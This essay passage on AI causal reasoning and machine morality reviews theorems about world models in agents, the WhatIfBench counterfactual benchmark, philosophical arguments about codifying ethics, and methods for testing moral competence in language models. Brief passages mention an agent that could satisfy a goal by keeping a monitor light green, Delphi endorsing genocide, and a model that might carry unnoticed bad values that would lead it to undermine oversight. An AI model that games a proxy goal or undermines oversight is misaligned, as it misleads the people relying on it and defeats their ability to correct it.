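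Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best possible decisions after every one of these changes, then in almost all such worlds its decisions are enough to reconstruct a complete causal model of everything that influences the score, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. The exceptions are so finely balanced that a world chosen at random has zero probability of being one. If the agent's average score can fall short of the best possible by up to *δ*, its decisions still give each probability in the model with an error of at most *γ*(*δ*), though some weak causal links may be lost. This bound is zero when *δ* is zero and grows in proportion to *δ* while *δ* is small. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has what it needs to decide well after such changes.

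The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an AI scores a point whenever it correctly predicts whether a patient will get worse. An outsider wants to find *p*, the probability that patients get worse if they have had a certain drug. He tells the AI that with probability *q* the patient has had the drug, and that otherwise doctors have done something that guarantees the patient won't get worse. The probability that the patient gets worse is then *qp*, so the AI should predict "worse" only when *qp* is more than one half. If its prediction switches at *q* = 0.625, then 0.625 × *p* = 0.5, and *p* is 0.8. (If *p* is less than one half, the outsider instead says that the doctors' action guarantees the patient will get worse.) Asking the same questions about patients who have had no drug shows whether the drug makes a difference. With enough of these questions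 the outsider can reconstruct the whole model, so the way the AI decides must already contain that information.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the world the same and varies the agent's goals. The paper assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and always has at least two actions available. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, or choices between such sequences, such as "fetch the chart and then find the doctor, or else ring the doctor". For every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent.

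Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem is that anyone who can query the agent's choices can calculate an estimate *P̂* such that:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.053 for goals of 201 steps. So an agent that can manage longer tasks must have learned its world more accurately. This holds even for an agent that often fails, if the tasks are long enough.

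The proof again relies on finding a point at which the agent's choice switches. For example, a hospital robot might have to push a stiff door a hundred times. Before it starts, it must press one of two buttons. It wins with the left button if the door opens *k* times or fewer, and with the right button otherwise. A competent robot presses the right button when *k* is small and the left when *k* is large. If a competent robot switches when *k* is about 70, the door must open about 70 per cent of the time.

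Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell at about the predicted rate as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Agents that plan only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that always makes the best choice when it has to reach its goal with its next move. It makes the same choices whatever the value of a given probability, so nobody could work out the probability from them. An AI trained only to give the approved reply to each message may be in a similar position. It could give excellent replies without having learned what happens to people after they read them.

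*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided *δ* is less than one half, and to worlds that the agent can't fully see. The result holds even if everything looks the same to the agent, because the goals still concern what really happens. Cifuentes points out that if people state the goals in terms of what the agent observes, the agent doesn't need to know the underlying world at all. A robot told to keep patients comfortable has to learn something about them, but it may only have to learn about the light on a monitor if its goal is to keep that light green.

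### Why the theorems stop short of the nurse

These theorems guarantee models that answer interventional questions. Richens and Everitt show that their agent's decisions contain the answer to every interventional question about the variables that influence its score, but they claim nothing about counterfactual questions. To see why, suppose an AI predicts deaths on the ward in the nurse example. Half the patients die under either model, however the hospital changes who gets the drug, so the best predictions are the same and can't show whether the AI has learned model A or model B.

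If the AI also had to predict well after changes to U, it would have to know which model was right. For example, if doctors fixed U at 1 and gave everyone the drug, all the patients would die in model A and none would die in model B. So an agent that copes with changes can come close to knowing what would have happened, if the changes cover the details that decide individual cases. A real ward has a great many such details, and nobody has a list of them.

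Richens and colleagues' theorem guarantees less causal knowledge than Richens and Everitt's. If a patient's fever and rash always appear together, an agent can pursue every goal perfectly without knowing whether one causes the other. Richens and colleagues say that a world model needs "additional structural assumptions" to support counterfactual simulation. They also caution that their proof shows that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

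The theorems still help the hopeful side, because they make it hard to believe that a machine could adapt to almost anything while knowing only correlations. But no real machine or normal adult adapts to every change on Richens and Everitt's list. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that adapts to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but they haven't proved it.

### WhatIfBench

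Language models do fairly well when a test supplies the mechanism. CounterBench contains formal questions that specify the causes and effects, much as models A and B do for the nurse. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) reports that six leading models scored between 77 and 86 per cent on it. The same models scored 90 to 93 per cent on IfQA, which requires short factual answers under an imaginary assumption.

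Wang and colleagues thought these tests were too tidy, so they made WhatIfBench, in which the model has to supply the mechanism itself. Its 220 questions include what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Of these questions, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about the humanities and social sciences, and 28 mix the two. The model answers in ordinary prose, and there is no single correct answer.

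Another language model, GPT-5.4, marks the answers in two ways. For the link score, it breaks an answer into separate claims and lists each place where the answer presents one claim as leading to another. It then checks whether the answer states that connection, and the score is the percentage of links that pass. For the criteria score, it gives marks from 1 to 10 on a list of requirements written for each question, such as keeping to the imaginary assumption and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two scores.

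| Model | Links, science | Links, humanities | Criteria, science | Criteria, humanities | Final, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.4 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 | 49.5 | 55.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9 | 49.4 | 48.3 | 43.2 | 52.3 |
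| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 49.6 | 52.2 | 46.9 | 52.0 |

Every model did worse on the humanities and social sciences than on science, by 8 to 16 points in the link scores but only 2 to 5 points in the criteria scores. This could count against the hopeful view, because moral judgement is about people and institutions far more often than about the natural world. The gap also seems to depend on how the researchers ask. When they gave GPT-5.5 instructions designed for counterfactual questions, its link score rose from 57.4 to 68.3 in the humanities and fell from 72.8 to 64.0 in science. A different set of instructions brought the two scores almost level, at 69.6 and 69.2. They tried this only with GPT-5.5, but much of its gap must come from how it sets out an answer rather than from what it knows about people.

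The link score also measures something narrower than good reasoning. GPT-5.4 was told to reject any link that a reader would have to fill in from general knowledge. A historian who wrote that the harvest failed and thousands starved could lose marks for not saying that people need food, while someone who clearly stated a false connection would lose none. Wang and colleagues state that the score is not a judgement about real causes.

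The analysis of the weaker answers, those with a final score below 60, is more informative. The most common fault in every model was a missing or unsupported step between a cause and its claimed effect. Drifting away from the imaginary assumption occurred in 14.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30 to 39 per cent of the other models'. Someone who made this mistake when judging the nurse would begin by supposing that she had withheld the drug and end by describing what the drug did to the patient.

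The marking seems reasonably sound. Its final scores correlated at 0.83 with those of human markers, whose scores correlated at 0.94 with one another. When Claude Sonnet 5 did the marking instead, the six models came out in the same order. But Wang and colleagues did not have people answer the questions, so we don't know whether an ordinary adult would score higher than 64.6. Most people would struggle to trace the consequences of a different dynasty through several centuries. No WhatIfBench scores seem to have been published for newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

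The models rank very differently on the three tests. Qwen3-Max came first on IfQA but fifth on WhatIfBench, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on CounterBench but fourth on WhatIfBench. This would be surprising if all three tests measured one ability. Following a stated mechanism and thinking of the relevant one are probably different skills, and someone judging a real case needs both.

### When recall looks like reasoning

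A language model that gives a good answer to a well-known counterfactual question may only be repeating what others have written. For example, if you asked people what would have happened if the *Titanic* had carried enough lifeboats, they would probably say that many more people would have lived. They may have worked this out, but more likely they have heard it before. A more thoughtful person might object that the crew ran out of time to launch even the boats they had, but many writers have made that point too, so a model could also be repeating it.

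WhatIfBench has this problem too. Wang and colleagues collected its questions from public sources, including Quora, an alternative history forum and the *xkcd* cartoonist's *What If* series, where people had often already discussed the answers. They reworded the questions, but a model trained on a long discussion of a question can still use it when the wording changes. The high scores may therefore come partly from memory.

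Memorisation can also lower a model's score. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which models relied on facts they knew when an imaginary assumption contradicted those facts. The twenty models that advised the survivor of an apocalypse to swap her goat for a car probably made a similar mistake, since they gave the famous answer to the original puzzle even though the puzzle had changed.

The danger is greater in moral cases because people tell such similar stories about them. When a nurse in a story gives a patient the wrong drug and the patient dies, the drug is nearly always the cause. A model that had learned only this pattern would predict that the patient would have lived without the drug, and that prediction would usually be correct.

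A better test would use an invented drug and several versions of the same case. In one version, the patient's artery had already burst and the drug has no effect on bleeding. In another, the drug poisons people who lack a certain enzyme, and the patient lacked it but was otherwise recovering well. A third gives only the equal death rates from a trial. The right answers are that without the drug he would have died anyway in the first version, that he would have lived in the second, and that nobody can tell in the third. A model that was repeating the usual story would give the same answer to all three. The testers should also change details that don't matter, such as the nurse's name or the colour of the pills, to check that the answer stays the same.

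Passing this test would show that a model can apply a mechanism when somebody states it. In a harder version, the model would have to infer the mechanism from clues in the notes, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure an hour before the nurse came in.

Researchers could also look inside the model. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment on a small language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board, and when the experimenters altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. This worked even for positions unlike any in its training. Something similar might be possible with the patient's notes. If researchers removed the burst artery from the model's internal representation of the case, its answer should no longer be that he would have died anyway. If the answer stayed the same, it had not depended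 on the artery.

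## Teaching morality by rules and by examples

Suppose investigators find that the patient would have lived if the nurse had not given him the drug. They still have to decide whether she did anything wrong, which depends on what nurses owe their patients. A machine that could answer every counterfactual question would still have to learn morality, either from rules that engineers write into it or from examples of good judgement. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued that rules will never be enough, and some sceptics conclude that a machine could not learn morality by either method.

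### One rule and its exceptions

Aristotle used the term "practical wisdom" for the ability to see what to do in a particular situation, and he did not think it could consist of general rules. He said that young people can be good at mathematics but are not yet wise, because wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years of experience. He thought that when a general law fits a case badly, a good judge should adapt it to the case, just as the builders of Lesbos used a soft lead ruler that bent to the shape of the stone.

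"Keep your promises" is as good a moral rule as any, but it soon needs amending, and each amendment brings a new mistake. (The geraniums come from the philosophers Ruth Groff and John Symons.)

| Rule | A case it seems to get wrong |
|---|---|
| Keep your promises. | A woman on her way to meet a friend for lunch finds a cyclist bleeding in the road. |
| Keep your promises unless breaking one would prevent serious harm. | A man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then gets the chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life. |
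| The same, but you may also break a promise if keeping it would cost you far more than breaking it would cost the other person. | A poor man has promised to repay £50 to a rich one, who would hardly miss it. |
| The same, but always pay money you have promised. | A robber lets his victim go in return for a promise of £50 tomorrow. |

Somebody could amend the last rule too, and lawyers have been drafting exceptions like these for centuries. The rule "keep your promises unless there is a better reason not to" needs no further exceptions, but as with the rule about dangerous callers, whoever applies it must still make the difficult judgement, in this case whether there is a better reason.

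In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argued that however carefully people drew up a moral code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong. To show that this does not make ethics irrational, he borrowed an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to add 2 writes 996, 998 and 1000, but then continues with 1004 and 1008. He insists that he is carrying on in the same way. His teacher can explain further, but the pupil may misunderstand that too. For McDowell, this shows that even arithmetic depends on people agreeing about what counts as carrying on in the same way.

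Like the pupil, a network might match its teachers on every example and then handle new cases as no person would, which is what Dreyfus feared. But people can test whether a particular network does this, and nobody demands proof in advance that a child will handle new cases correctly.

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy argued that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, which would explain why moral rules keep running into exceptions. For example, if a joke will make everyone laugh, that is usually a reason to tell it. But if the joke is about a shy colleague's stammer, the laughter is what makes it cruel. A program that always counted laughter as a fixed number of points in favour of telling a joke would get the second case wrong, whatever the number.

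This is a serious objection to adding up points, but not to neural networks. The drug in model B saved patients who had a certain gene and killed those who lacked it, so its effect also reversed with the circumstances. Even a small network can learn a pattern like that if it has a layer of units between its input and output. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have also pointed out that the reversals might follow rules. So neither Dancy's claim nor the failure so far to finish the list of exceptions proves that morality can't be codified, but together they make it a reasonable bet that nobody will ever write the code down.

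### From "not codifiable" to "not learnable"

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons conclude that no program could have practical wisdom. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could train a machine on many admirable decisions until it behaved well even in new situations. They compare this machine to a nice teenager who has good intentions and habits but insists that a promise is a promise. A wise adult knows when to break the rule. Groff and Symons think a machine could never know this, because it acts only on rules or on probabilities derived from its training examples, and no rule gives the wise answer in every situation.

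They also argue that a machine could not rank its principles. Suppose its makers use one set of examples to teach it respect for individual patients and another to teach fairness between them. When the two principles conflict over a scarce treatment, the machine would seem to need a third set to learn which matters more, and perhaps a fourth to learn when to trust the third. But its makers don't have to teach the principles separately. They can use whole cases in which an experienced doctor has already weighed both, and train the network until its answers match hers.

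Part of their main argument is sound. Every program, including one that runs a trained network, is a finite set of instructions. So if no finite set of rules gives the right answer in every case, no program does either. But this shows only that a machine could not be morally infallible. Ordinary adults also sometimes break promises they should keep, and they are still moral agents. To show that a machine could not learn morality as well as they have, a sceptic would have to show that no finite set of rules gets as many cases right as a decent person does. The trouble with "keep your promises" shows that short rules in everyday words go wrong. It is not evidence against longer rules, and a network's weights amount to a rule billions of numbers long that nobody wrote.

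Groff and Symons reply that practical wisdom is a power that no regular pattern of cause and effect could capture, even a probabilistic one, so the length of the rule is not the problem. They acknowledge that anyone who believes in such a power must give up the common view that causation consists of regular sequences. Their argument therefore depends more on a claim about people than on anything special to machines. If a wise woman's brain follows the laws of physics, and a computer could in principle calculate what those laws imply, then some program would judge as she does. If no such calculation could reproduce her wisdom, Groff and Symons are right, but they need a theory of causation that many philosophers reject. They also admit that little of their argument will be conclusive for Kantians or utilitarians.

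Their charge of conformism is more troubling in practice. A system that learns to match what is normal or probable in its examples will tend to share its teachers' blind spots, as a model trained on the papers of a slave colony probably would. That is a good reason to choose the examples carefully and to test whether the system can criticise those examples.

### The halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, tries to reach a similar conclusion from mathematics. He relies on a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. It shows that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run for ever. Suppose a programmer had such a checker. She could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker's answer is "it stops", the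 program runs for ever, and if the answer is "it runs for ever", the program stops. Either answer would be wrong, so nobody can build the checker.

Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned its moral commitments from data. It is about to bomb an airbase when civilians gather there, perhaps because the enemy is using them as human shields. The drone has to reconsider, but its calculation might never finish, and then it would carry out the strike without having decided to. He argues that no "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee in advance that the drone will reach a decision. He thinks a moral agent must always be able to decide in time, so he concludes that the drone isn't one.

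The theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs. It doesn't prevent engineers from proving that a particular program always stops. They can also guarantee this with a timer that makes the drone abort if it hasn't reached a decision within two seconds. An ordinary neural network hardly needs a timer, because it does a fixed number of calculations for each output. A language model could keep producing words forever, but developers limit the length of its answers. Passamonti leaves open how much the problem affects machines with hand-written rules, though an endless loop is easier to write by hand than to find in an ordinary neural network.

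Aborting because time has run out involves little moral judgement, but people fall back on defaults too, and armies train soldiers in what to do when there is no time to think. Passamonti says that a human operator in the drone's position "would always decide on a new action". Some operators would freeze, though, and nobody can guarantee in advance that a particular one won't. If moral agency requires that guarantee, no human being has ever been a moral agent. A sceptic could answer that Turing's result does not apply to human minds because they are not computers, which may be true, but there would still be no guarantee that a particular operator will decide.

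### Learning about harm

The philosopher Alejandro Rosas makes the opposing argument in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a paper in which each author or pair of authors writes separately. He takes human-level intelligence to mean the ability to know facts in any domain, including social relationships. A machine with that ability would learn what harms and helps people. Rosas adds that if it could learn every kind of fact by itself, it could arguably learn moral rules by itself too. He thinks blocking only the moral learning would be disastrous, because the machine would then avoid harm to itself but ignore harm to others.

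The first step is convincing, since a machine that did not know that people resent being lied to would lack knowledge every adult has. The step to moral rules is less convincing, because it could mean learning which rules people hold or which rules are right. An anthropologist can find out when a clan's code requires a revenge killing and still think that nobody should carry one out. A machine might know our rules in the same detached way. Rosas treats knowing that harm is bad as a further step, and he recommends guiding a machine's moral learning as parents guide a child's.

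The philosopher Peter Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, offers a way to narrow this gap. He identifies moral thinking by features that rival moral theories share: it is impartial, general, consistent, independent of anyone's special authority, able to guide action, and concerned with the harm or benefit to everyone affected. He argues that children come to think this way through the same general learning that teaches them about objects and causes, without an inborn moral faculty.

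Railton thinks general learning can do this because it produces more than habits. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain activity traces routes through it, including shortcuts the rat has never taken. People can similarly imagine what an act would be like for somebody else, and this tends to make them disapprove of acts that hurt others. If machines can also build models that go beyond their examples, Groff and Symons are too quick to say that training can only produce good habits.

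In a 2022 lecture at Oxford, Railton described how children show some independence from an early age. Toddlers who have played a game together will share the reward even if an adult gives it all to one of them, and children of three or four resist instructions to hurt someone or treat them unfairly. He suggested that machines might learn to notice what matters morally and respond well to it without being conscious or full moral agents. He compared this to chess, where programmers used to write experts' knowledge into programs by hand, but later programs played better after learning from games against themselves, with no feedback except whether they had won.

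Moral life has nothing like checkmate, though, and Railton accepts that chess has a much clearer standard of success. A network has to learn from some signal, which in ethics is usually other people's approval, and people sometimes approve of terrible things. In a reply to Railton, Greene (2017) argues that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided intuitions. He draws on the difference between model-free learning, which repeats whatever has worked before, and model-based learning, which predicts what an act will lead to. Burr and Keeling, in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, connect model-free learning, which is quick and habitual, with a familiar moral failing, that people are moved to help someone suffering nearby but not someone on the other side of the world. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, an article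 in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, similarly denies that intuitions deserve trust just because a sophisticated system learned them.

These objections apply to people as much as to machines. They are good reasons not to trust a machine's moral intuitions blindly, but they don't show that a machine couldn't learn morality about as well as we do.

An AI might not need many examples to learn morality. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) modelled a learner that observes a few people making moral decisions, infers how much weight each of them gives to the welfare of relatives, friends and strangers, and adjusts its own values accordingly. The model can reach judgements about people it has never encountered, even when its observations are sparse and unreliable. But its designers built in the idea that moral decisions involve trading off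 people's welfare, so the model does not have to learn that welfare matters.

### Three ways to build a moral machine

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen sorted methods for building moral machines into three kinds. Top-down methods start from moral rules or theories, bottom-up methods let a machine learn from examples or experience, and hybrid methods combine the two. Wallach and Allen expected engineers to need a hybrid.

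Alan Winfield, one of Poulsen's co-authors, helped build a robot that used the top-down approach. In experiments published in 2014, it predicted what would happen next and followed a rule to keep other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. It reliably saved a single robot, but when two headed for the hole at once, it kept recalculating which one to save, and in 14 of 33 trials it took so long that both fell in. Passamonti's worry about machines that fail to decide in time is therefore justified, but the fault lay in the robot's design, and a rule to stick with the first choice would have helped. Hand-written rules are also easy to corrupt. Winfield reports in Poulsen and colleagues that changing less than one line of code turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one.

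The best-known bottom-up system is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. Its developers trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements by American crowd workers. Human evaluators agreed with 92.1 per cent of its answers to new questions, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, an earlier language model without this training. Delphi was sensitive to context in roughly the way Dancy describes. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save your child was all right, and that exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child was wrong.

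But people who tried Delphi online soon found that it approved of genocide if it made everybody happy, and that it rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. In the training examples, "if it makes everybody happy" probably appeared with harmless acts, and few crowd workers would have thought to add that happiness doesn't excuse genocide. So a system can agree with people on nine ordinary questions in ten and still give a monstrous answer to an unusual one, much like Wittgenstein's pupil, who adds correctly up to 1000 and then goes wrong.

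Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson combine rules and examples in their method for a robot that cares for elderly people. They represent moral dilemmas as conflicts between duties, such as respecting a patient's choices, following the doctor's instructions and preventing harm. If a patient asks for a fourth glass of wine, for example, respecting his choice conflicts with preventing harm. A program learns how to weigh the duties from cases in which ethicists agree on the right action. It produces a principle that people can read, so they can see why the robot acted as it did. This is a small working example of the ranking that Groff and Symons found hard to imagine. However, the Andersons avoid the hardest questions because they would not let a machine act alone where ethicists disagree.

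Some developers of language models now use a much larger hybrid. In 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a model answers a question, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers, then have it compare pairs of answers according to the principles. These comparisons guide further training, along with human ratings of how helpful the answers are. The resulting assistant was less harmful and less evasive than one trained on human ratings alone. But with too much of this training, it became harsh or kept adding the same comforting phrases to its answers. Rather like Groff and Symons's teenager, it had picked up a considerate person's manner without learning when to use it.

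Written principles do not settle what to do when they conflict. Groff and Symons report that Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained to follow a list of rules, followed them fairly reliably but could not decide between them. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, is partly an attempt to avoid this problem. In it, Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and explains the reasons for most of the rules it does give. The company acknowledges that rules are predictable and harder to manipulate, but points out that they cannot cover every situation.

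Anthropic also worries that training a model to follow a rule may teach it unintended lessons. If developers trained a model to always recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional subject, even when this would not help the person, the model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

The constitution still contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Anthropic does not want a model to weigh these against other considerations, because mistakes would be catastrophic and a clever argument might mislead it. Someone might similarly resolve never to drive after drinking, however sober they feel. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, not to undermine human oversight even if its wider ethical judgement favours doing so, since training may have given it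 bad values that nobody has noticed.

So Anthropic largely agrees with McDowell about rules, and has concluded that it should teach models judgement as well as rules. The document shows only what Anthropic hopes for. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model behaved better after training only on what it would say about ethical principles if interrupted. This is some evidence that stated principles can change conduct, but it is far from showing that a model has learned when a promise should give way.

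### Moral categories inside language models

A language model may learn something about morality before anyone gives it a constitution. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched inside 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families for five categories from a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Seven of the models had little training beyond predicting text, and the other seven were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions.

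They took an existing set of short scenarios and used GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, to expand it to about 200 for each category, plus a similar number about breaches of mere convention. People then checked the scenarios. As a model finished reading a scenario, the researchers recorded the list of numbers that represented its internal state at each layer. If *A* is the set of scenarios about care and *B* is a set for comparison, the direction for care at a given layer is:

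*v* = average state over *A* − average state over *B*

They scaled *v* to length 1 and used it to score Reddit posts that people had already labelled by category. The labelled posts tended to score higher than the comparison posts for all five categories, in all seven models that had only learned to predict text. But the differences were often small. At the best layer for each category, the two sets of scores were between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations apart, so they overlapped heavily. Further training strengthened some categories and weakened others but did not create them.

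To find out whether the models used these directions, the researchers added a multiple of one to a model's internal state as it answered a questionnaire about moral values:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* made the model's answers give more weight to the category, and a negative *α* less. The effect was nearly proportional in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and category. Modest changes left the models' general abilities intact. In four of the models, Yu and colleagues also changed only the ten more specific components that best matched each direction, such as ones that respond to physical suffering. This usually had a larger effect.

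This is good evidence that the categories affect the models' output about morality, and that they can arise without anyone writing moral rules for the models. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' further conclusion that human morality has several distinct parts, because they chose the five categories in advance and built a direction for each. A direction for care might also partly track mentions of injury and illness, not just concern for the people who suffer them.

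Moral judgement also requires more than having the categories. The man with the geraniums knows that loyalty to his colleague is at stake, but he still has to decide how much it matters that day. Researchers could test whether a model uses the category of loyalty to judge by giving it many cases in which loyalty conflicts with care and weakening its direction for loyalty. If it does use the category, its verdicts should change in the cases that loyalty had decided and stay the same in the others.

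## Telling moral competence from imitation

Looking for a category such as loyalty inside a model requires special tools and access to its internal states. Most researchers use the simpler method of asking a model moral questions and marking the answers. But a model may answer correctly because the question was in its training data, or because the wording reveals the answer.

Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. Their roadmap relies on the distinction between moral performance and moral competence, which one of them, the philosopher Joshua May, discusses in his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating models as human,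 points out that current models have no moral competence if the term includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others as well as giving the right answers for the right reasons. These further qualities matter for moral agency, but it is easier to test whether a model gives the right answers for the right reasons.

Moral competence is still hard to measure. Models have been trained on most published moral test questions and the commentary on them. Their answers are also brittle. In one case, researchers got opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they asked for a short reply or offered multiple choice. Testing is harder still because so many details can matter morally. Lying to your wife is usually wrong but is fine if you are planning her surprise party, whereas the day of the week on which you lie makes no difference. Norms vary between cultures, so a tester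 in one country may mark down an answer that would be sensible in another.

Haas and colleagues propose tests that could confirm competence and adversarial tests designed to expose failures. In a confirming test, researchers swap morally relevant and irrelevant details in and out of a scenario and see which ones change the answer. An adversarial test uses an unfamiliar question that a model will get wrong if it guesses what people usually say. UAB Reporter mentions one about artificial insemination and half-brothers. Such a case might involve a man who donates sperm so that his infertile son and daughter-in-law can have a baby, who will genetically be the son's half-brother. A model that linked this to the many texts condemning incest might call it wrong, though nobody has committed incest. A better answer would consider whether everyone involved had freely agreed.

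### Building a test

Testers should begin with an unpublished case, which rules out trolley problems and letters to advice columns. Suppose Martin is selling his old car to his colleague Colin for £900. Martin writes a long message to a language model about the car's colour, the weather and the holiday he hopes to pay for. Halfway through, he mentions that the brake pedal sometimes needs two pushes and that Colin hasn't noticed. He asks only whether £900 is a fair price. A competent adviser would tell him to warn Colin about the brakes. The message shouldn't contain words like "honest" or "dangerous", because a model might react to those words without connecting the brakes to Colin's safety.

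The testers then write other versions, changing only one thing in each so they can tell what caused any change in the advice. In one, Colin is a mechanic who knows about the brakes and wants the car for parts, so Martin has nothing to confess. In another, the car is green instead of blue, which shouldn't affect the advice. A third leaves out whether Colin knows, so the model should ask, or say what Martin ought to do in either case.

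The testers should present each version in a separate conversation, since a model that sees them together could infer what is being tested. They should also repeat each version several times, because a model's answers vary by chance. Before they start, they should check that people with different moral outlooks agree about which changes ought to alter the verdict. Otherwise they may fail a model just because its moral judgments are stricter than their own.

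### Twelve changes in forty pairs

Suppose a system gives the right verdict in 90 per cent of familiar cases (all figures in this example are invented). Testers write 40 new pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair differ in one relevant fact, which should change the verdict from "acceptable" to "wrong". The system's verdict changes in 12 pairs and stays the same in 28.

If the system were as accurate on these 40 pairs as on familiar cases, it would get 8 of the 80 verdicts wrong. Those errors could affect at most 8 pairs, so the verdict would change in at least 32 pairs, or 80 per cent. It changed in only 12. In each of the other 28 pairs, the system gave the same verdict twice and must have been wrong once. It therefore got at most 52 of the 80 verdicts right, or 65 per cent, while a system that ignored the relevant fact altogether would get 50 per cent. Bad luck in the choice of pairs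 is unlikely to explain this result. If the pairs are a fair sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for how often the verdict changes runs from about 18 to 45 per cent.

We can conclude that the score of 90 per cent does not carry over to these cases, and that the system often fails to respond to facts that matter. Whether the 12 changes count in its favour depends on how often its verdict also changes in response to irrelevant details. If its verdict changed in 11 of 40 pairs that differed only in a detail such as the colour of a car, the 12 changes would probably be noise. If it changed in only one of those pairs, the system would be responding to relevant facts, though not nearly often enough.

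The result would not show why the system failed. It may have overlooked the brakes, or noticed them and given them too little weight. Testers could investigate by asking it to list what matters in the case. The result also would not show that the 90 per cent came from memory, because the new cases may be harder.

If the verdict changed in all 40 relevant pairs and none of the irrelevant ones, that would be good evidence of competence, at least for the kinds of fact in the test. A sceptic could say that the system was still imitating, since it learned from what people had written. But competence depends on what guides a verdict now, and people can acquire it by copying others. Martin, too, learned from other people that a seller should mention bad brakes.

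### Finding what matters

Researchers have seldom built tests like this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 66 used a fixed set of cases, and 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the opinion of crowd workers. Only 23 tested whether models could pick out or weigh the morally relevant features of a case, and only 3 tested whether models could tell that they needed more information. Nearly all presented cases in which somebody had already selected the facts that mattered, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model.

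Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested what happens when researchers stop doing that work. They gave six language models 12 cases from published studies. For each case, the models had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and say what else they would want to know. Members of the public did the same, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

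A second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories, with the moral language removed and the important facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. It also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people compared the answers. The table gives the chance, calculated from the study's coefficients, that a judge would prefer a model's list of relevant features to one by a member of the public. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

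| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

No model did significantly worse than the public on the published cases, but three did on the new ones. On the new cases, the models still gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did, so their main weakness was in noticing and weighing what mattered. The new cases were both unfamiliar and cluttered, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the models' difficulty. Twelve cases is also a small sample, and developers have long since replaced all six models.

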